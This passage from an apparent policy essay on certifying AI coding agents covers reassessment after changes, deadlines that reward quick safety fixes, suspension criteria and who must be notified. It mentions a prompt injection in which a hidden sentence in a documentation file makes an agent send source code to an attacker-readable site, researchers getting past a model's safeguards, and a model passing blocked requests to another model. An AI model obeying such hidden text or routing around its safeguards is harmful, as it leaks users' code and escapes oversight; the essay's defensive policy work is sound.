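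Next, the vendor lets the agent merge small changes without an employee's approval. This requires a full reassessment, because the original assessment relied on a qualified employee reading each request. The change may take only one line in a settings file, and the agent may still pass every automatic test because it writes the same code as before. Until the reassessment is done, the vendor can offer the feature switched off, and the log marks an agent as uncertified if the customer has switched the feature on.

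Finally, a researcher reports that a sentence hidden in a documentation file makes the agent send source code to an approved website where an attacker can read it. The vendor can remove the site from the approved list within a day. This change only narrows the agent's permissions, so the repaired version should keep the certificate while the assessor tries to defeat the repair.

### The incentive to delay a safety fix

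Under a stricter rule, the vendor might have waited to fix the flaw. Suppose the certificate brings in $100,000 of sales a week, any change to the agent suspends the certificate for eight weeks, and the next scheduled reassessment is eight weeks away. Fixing the flaw now costs the vendor $800,000 in sales. If the flaw has a 1% chance each week of causing an incident that costs the vendor $5 million, waiting costs it an expected $400,000, so it waits. If the same incident would cost customers another $15 million, waiting costs the vendor and its customers an expected $1.6 million in total. Makers of encryption modules face a similar choice when repairing a module takes it outside its certificate.

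A scheme can reverse this incentive with two deadlines. A release that only blocks an attack, removes a tool or narrows a permission keeps the certificate for 30 days while the assessor examines it at no extra fee. The unrepaired version loses the certificate 14 days after the vendor learns of a serious flaw. In the example, the vendor no longer loses any sales by fixing the flaw at once. If it waits eight weeks, it goes six weeks without a certificate and loses $600,000, on top of the expected incident costs.

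The second deadline works only if the certification body knows when the vendor learned of the flaw. Outside researchers should therefore report flaws to the vendor and the certification body at the same time. Vendors may try to bundle new features with a fix, but the assessor can spot this by comparing the log entries.

A fast fix can itself cause damage. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes had caused recent outages. The automatic tests should still run before an emergency release, and the vendor should be able to restore the old version with the affected tool switched off. If no safe fix is ready within 14 days, the vendor should be able to keep the certificate by switching off the tool.

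### Suspending a certificate

Certification bodies for management systems already publish grounds for suspension. PJR lists falsification, missed audits, late corrections and serious valid complaints. Amtivo may order a special audit after a serious incident. A scheme for agents also has to define a serious incident, and AI companies have no agreed scale for rating how serious an incident is.

The lack of a scale mattered in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order gave no specific details of the concern. *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a source who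 said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but other researchers can repeat the comparison. The company has proposed grading such bypasses by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort they take and how easily people can find them. A certification body could adopt similar criteria and publish in advance the grade that leads to suspension.

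This was a government order rather than a certificate suspension, but it shows what customers need when a system suddenly loses approval. Suspending a certificate should not automatically switch an agent off, because a hospital or bank may need time to move the work to people or another system. The replacement also needs checking. Since its return, Fable 5 has passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent built on Fable 5 may do part of its work with a model the laboratory never tested.

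| Who must hear | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The evidence, and how to appeal | At once |
| Customers running the agent | The affected versions, and which tools or permissions to switch off | At once |
| The model's developer, and vendors of other agents built on the model | How the attack works, if the fault is in the model | At once |
| Insurers and regulators | The affected versions, and what harm has occurred | The same day |
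| The public, through a register | The certificate's status and the affected versions | Within 24 hours |
| People whose data or money the agent mishandled | What happened to them, from the company that used the agent | As soon as that company knows |

Attackers can watch a register for suspensions, just as they could watch for missing website seals, so the short delay before the public notice gives customers time to protect themselves. A longer delay would mislead new buyers, and the news would probably leak anyway if the agent had many customers. The register should leave out the details of the attack until a repair is available.

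*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes publishing suspensions in tamper-evident logs so that insurers, regulators and operators see the same status. Other websites that display the certificate also need to update, and PJR already notifies the owners of industry databases when a certificate's status changes. The certification body should lift a suspension only after an assessor has tested the repaired version, and the register should keep a record of the suspension so that later buyers can ask about it.
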